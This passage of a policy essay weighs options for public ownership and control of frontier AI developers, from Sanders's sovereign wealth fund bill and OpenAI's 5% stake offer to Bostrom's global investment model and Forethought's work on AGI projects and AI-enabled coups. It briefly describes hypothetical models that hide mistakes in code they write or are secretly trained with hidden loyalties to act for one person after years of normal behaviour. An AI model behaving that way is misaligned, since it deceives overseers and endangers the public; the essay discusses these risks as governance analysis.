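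The bill also faces constitutional problems. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, but they might doubt that a demand for half of a company's stock is really a tax. Under the Constitution, Congress must also divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. A tax on owning property is usually direct, which is presumably why the bill calls its charge an excise on AI activity.

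The commission's independence is doubtful too. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same protection before the Supreme Court widened the president's power to remove officials in 2026. A president who could dismiss the commissioners at will would control half the votes in every large American AI company as well as the armed forces.

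Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists only one sponsor. The bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. He called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, citing Axios, reports that in 2027 he plans to reintroduce a different bill, which would pause advanced AI.

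### A 5% share, and control without shares

OpenAI has discussed giving the government a far smaller stake. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman suggested 5%, then worth about $42.6 billion, as part of a plan for equal stakes in all the leading American developers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI would donate the shares to a fund for citizens and that Anthropic was not in the talks.

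It is unclear whether the shares would carry votes, though 5% of the votes would rarely decide anything. The nearest precedent is the government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which has risen sharply in value but doesn't let the public direct the company. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the shares cost $8.9 billion and were worth roughly $41 billion in October 2026. The stake came with no board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

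A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, would come to only $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value every year, each person would get about $6 a year.

OpenAI made the offer while the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). One investor called the proposal a "political move" to win favour. Offering a regulator a $42.6 billion gift during such a decision gives people reason to be suspicious, even if citizens would eventually get the money. Axios also reports that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

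A government can gain effective control of a company without owning any of it, through contracts, security clearances, export controls and reviews before release. Some people call this soft nationalization. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to comply with an export-control directive, and restored access only after the government was satisfied with the company's safety measures. The government's influence can extend to who runs a company. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes the White House as instrumental in reinstating Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, although the government owned no Nvidia shares.

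It can be harder to hold people to account under soft nationalization than under open ownership. The senator's commissioners would have to publish their votes, but an official who phones a chief executive leaves no public record. If the company then withholds a model, outsiders may not know whether to blame its managers or the official.

### Nationalizing developers that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over an AI developer only after investors have given up on it. They would split each failed company in two. Its researchers would join public agencies similar to the national laboratories, and its data centres would become something like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices.

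Waiting for a company to fail would avoid much of the legal trouble, because the government could buy what was left at a low price. If the government seized Anthropic at investors' November 2026 valuation, it would owe shareholders about $1.1 trillion. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had failed by early December 2026.

Schneier and Sanders want Congress to oversee the agencies, and they want researchers to earn civil service pay. They accept that some researchers would leave if private laboratories could still pay more. This is a serious problem unless every private developer fails at the same time. The best researchers could join the companies that remain, leaving the government with many computers and an old model.

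Inspectors general and journalists could see more of a public agency's unclassified records than of a company's. But the Department of Energy, which owns most of the national laboratories, also owned the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant, where its contractor committed environmental crimes. An agency would have sovereign immunity, and New York's frontier AI law wouldn't cover it. Under Senator Sanders's plan, OpenAI would remain a company, so California could probably still sue it, although the public would bear half the cost of any fine through its shares.

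### A single government-led project

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has considered what might happen if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it in effect governed the world. Its paper *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that taking this possibility seriously gives us more reason to want a government-led project than a private one. The paper describes its conclusions as weakly held and does not claim that a government-led project would be best overall.

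Part of the reasoning is about whom an AGI would obey. A company's AGI would probably answer to its chief executive or its board. Nobody designed boards to exercise political power, and a chief executive with AGI could outwit or ignore the directors. Democracies at least have experience of restraining rulers. Forethought also expects the government to take over a successful private project, hastily and without involving other countries, so it would be better to plan a public one.

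The paper recommends a coalition of democratic countries, since the other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian. Each member's share of the vote would be fixed in advance and weighted roughly by size. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. But a country might use AGI to increase its population quickly and take over if each person had one vote. The arrangement would be temporary, so that members could renegotiate it once they understood AGI better.

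Votes alone wouldn't restrain the country that hosted the project. Suppose a coalition of ten governments votes to stop training, but the computers are in Texas and the American president orders the staff to continue. The other nine would need a way to enforce the decision, such as control over equipment the project needed to make more chips. Forethought suggests including the whole chip supply chain in the coalition, which would help if members kept control of their own parts.

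A project run by one government would be harder still to check. Only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project while it was building the first atomic bombs. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. An AGI project might be harder to hide because it would need enormous data centres and researchers who are already well known, but officials could still conceal its models' capabilities.

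An advisory commission to Congress recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and the national laboratories to speed up science but leaves the frontier developers privately owned.

### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one foreign country. The host government, probably the United States, could still ban dangerous products or halt a company's development until it met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the companies or impose punitive taxes, and the companies would put data centres in several countries to make seizure harder.

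Wide ownership would give powerful people everywhere a reason to defend the company's property rights, and rivals such as China would have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned. Bostrom considers wide ownership more realistic than an international laboratory, which could take years to negotiate. It also resembles the present system. Anthropic's shares trade publicly, and an Abu Dhabi investment firm, MGX, had already invested in the company.

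Bostrom also argues that the plan would be fairer to the world than an American project. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a group owns something equally and everyone else has none of it, the coefficient is 1 minus the group's share of the population. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, so a project they all owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is slightly lower, between 0.90 and 0.92.

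However, this measures who gets the money better than it measures who has control. Bostrom would allow some shares to carry 1,000 votes each, though he hopes that both votes and profits would be widely spread. If a company had a million ordinary shares with one vote each and its founders held 1,000 of the 1,000-vote shares, they would have half the votes with about 0.1% of the stock. Anthropic's founders already control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, regardless of how many of its shares foreigners buy.

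The promises not to nationalize could also fail when they mattered most. Congress can repeal a law, and a president who believed that AGI would decide a war might ignore a treaty. Other countries could respond by seizing the data centres on their soil, and that threat might deter some presidents.

### The gains from ownership and the owner's conflict

The senator's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American just over $1,000 a year. But the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. A developer that loses money, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, has little to pay dividends with. If the fund did sell shares, the public would lose some of its shareholder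 votes.

The public can also share in the gains without voting rights. In October 2026 Anthropic pledged 5% of its stock to its own charitable fund, subject to shareholders' approval, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The stake would be worth about $55 billion at the public offering price. The fund would get another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set level. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* notes that AI companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries. The government could also share the money through taxes, in which case Congress would choose the beneficiaries.

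The better argument for public ownership is about control. In an LPE Project article, the scholars who proposed the stock tax call for giving the public "a voice inside" the largest AI firms. The fund's directors could vote for three more months of safety tests that private investors, who want returns, would reject. But they couldn't remove all the financial pressure, because Anthropic would have to pay for the computing it has ordered no matter who owned its shares.

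A government that owns shares in an AI company also has a reason to want the company to grow. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, fear that such a government would relax safety rules and suppress competitors to protect its investment, so they prefer taxes and a publicly built model that would compete with private ones. Suppose a $1 trillion developer would lose 10% of its value if a regulator delayed a dangerous model. A government with 5% of the shares would lose $5 billion, and one with half of them would lose $50 billion. Many voters might also object to a safety rule that reduced their annual payments from the shares. Such payments can fall sharply. The dividend that Alaska has paid its residents from oil money for decades fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

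Sanders and Schneier argue that Norway's investments in oil companies have discouraged it from acting on climate change. That may be partly true, but Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991, even though the state owns most of the largest producer. Governments have some interest in growth even without owning shares. The US, for example, takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. But the tax applies to every company, so it gives officials less reason than shares would to favour one developer over another.

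The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, has nearly the opposite worry, that officials in the boardroom would slow innovation. Whether the fund pushed for speed or caution would depend on who ran it, which could change after an election.

Favouritism is a more consistent problem. The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, mostly without Congress's approval, according to the libertarian Cato Institute. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that the government is like a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". A government that owned half of OpenAI and none of a new competitor could review OpenAI's models faster than the competitor's. Owning half of every large developer would reduce this temptation, but companies below the $200 million threshold would still be at a disadvantage.

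The government could also use its position for political ends. Trump announced the Intel investment days after demanding that its chief executive resign. The chief executive kept his job, and Trump said he had asked the executive for 10% of the company. Even if Intel gained from the deal, its managers had little freedom to refuse. A president with directors on an AI developer's board could press for a chatbot that described him favorably.

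The conflict gets worse if the government is also the developer's customer. Suppose engineers find that a model sometimes hides mistakes in the software it writes, and fixing it would take four months. The army wants to keep using the model, the Treasury wants to protect its shares, and the safety regulator wants a recall. All three report to the same president, so the regulator could easily lose. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and a publicly owned AI developer would need at least as much separation from its regulator. The senator's bill leaves safety regulation to other bodies but puts his commission inside the Treasury.

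### Is a company less likely than a state to dominate?

Forethought prefers a government-led project, but its paper contains a good argument for private development. The first developer of AGI might use it to build ever better AI, until nobody else could resist the developer. If the developer is a company, its government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can take control of the company if it becomes too powerful. No similar body has that power over a government. Other countries can threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment, but they may not be able to stop it. A company is therefore the least likely of the possible developers to end up governing the world.

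This depends partly on how far ahead the leader gets. If several companies reach AGI within a few months of one another and none can stop the others, no single developer can dominate, whether public or private. Forethought thinks a sudden, large lead is possible but doesn't know how likely it is.

The government has more force today. Anthropic had to switch off its best models when it received a government directive in June, and it couldn't have stopped the police from entering its offices. But an army that depends on one company's AI may hesitate to act against that company. The American military kept using Claude in a war while the government was calling Anthropic a security risk. If AI ran most of the army's drones and communications, and the supplier could disable it remotely, the government might lose its advantage.

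It is less certain that the government would notice in time. Officials may examine some new models for up to 30 days before release, but a company that wanted power could simply not release its best model. If the company's AI researchers made a normal year's progress every month, then by the end of a 30-day review the company would have a model a year ahead of the one officials had examined. OpenAI took weeks to realise what its own agents were doing in 2026, and a government that relies on a company's reports will usually learn of a problem even later. Inspectors inside the company would help a great deal, and the government can send them without buying any shares.

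Even a government that saw a reason to act against a company might be unwilling to if it wanted the company's success or donations. A US president may also need Congress's permission to seize a company. In April 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. Companies threatened under the Defense Production Act, as Anthropic was, could rely on that ruling if the act didn't clearly authorise the president's order. The ruling protects companies from presidents, but it could also delay a justified takeover for weeks when the government had only days.

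A successful takeover would stop the company from threatening to dominate the world, but the government might then pose that threat itself. Truman gave the steel mills back, but a government that seized an AI model could copy it before returning it, and no court order could ensure that every copy was deleted. The argument that companies are safer because a state can seize them therefore works only if something restrains the state afterwards. It would be safer if the government could stop a company's training but could not take the model. Under Bostrom's plan, which aims at roughly this, the host government could halt development but would promise not to seize the company.

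### If leaders act together

Forethought's argument also assumes that the government and the company are on opposite sides. If a president and a chief executive want to seize power together, the government's force protects the company, government inspectors report to one of the plotters, and nobody in charge wants to intervene. The two may not need to plan the takeover. A president could keep giving a friendly company contracts and protection from competitors while the company gave him exclusive access to its best models.

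*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. Plotters have always needed help from many people, some of whom may not cooperate. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, officials may resign, and somebody may warn the press. AI could do much of the work plotters need these people for.

Suppose a coup needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, that chance rises to 82%.

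The three researchers identify several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer's staff could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the model might behave normally for years in thousands of offices and weapons before acting on his orders. Or a few people could have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

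Public ownership wouldn't necessarily prevent any of these. A single government project would concentrate access the most, especially if it were secret and answered to one president. The senator's commission could make a secret loyalty harder to hide, because its directors could demand an audit of the training data. But if a president controlled the commission, those directors could help him get a loyal model from several companies instead of one. Competing private developers give the public some protection, because a rival's model might help expose a plot. That protection depends on the rivals being nearly as capable and on the government not having shut them down.

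Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. A president's lawyers might object that requiring models to refuse such help lets a supplier overrule an elected commander, as the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits. Congress could partly answer that objection by writing the requirement into law, so that the supplier would be following a rule made by elected officials. It could also give its own investigators and the courts access to models as good as the president's, whoever owned the developer.
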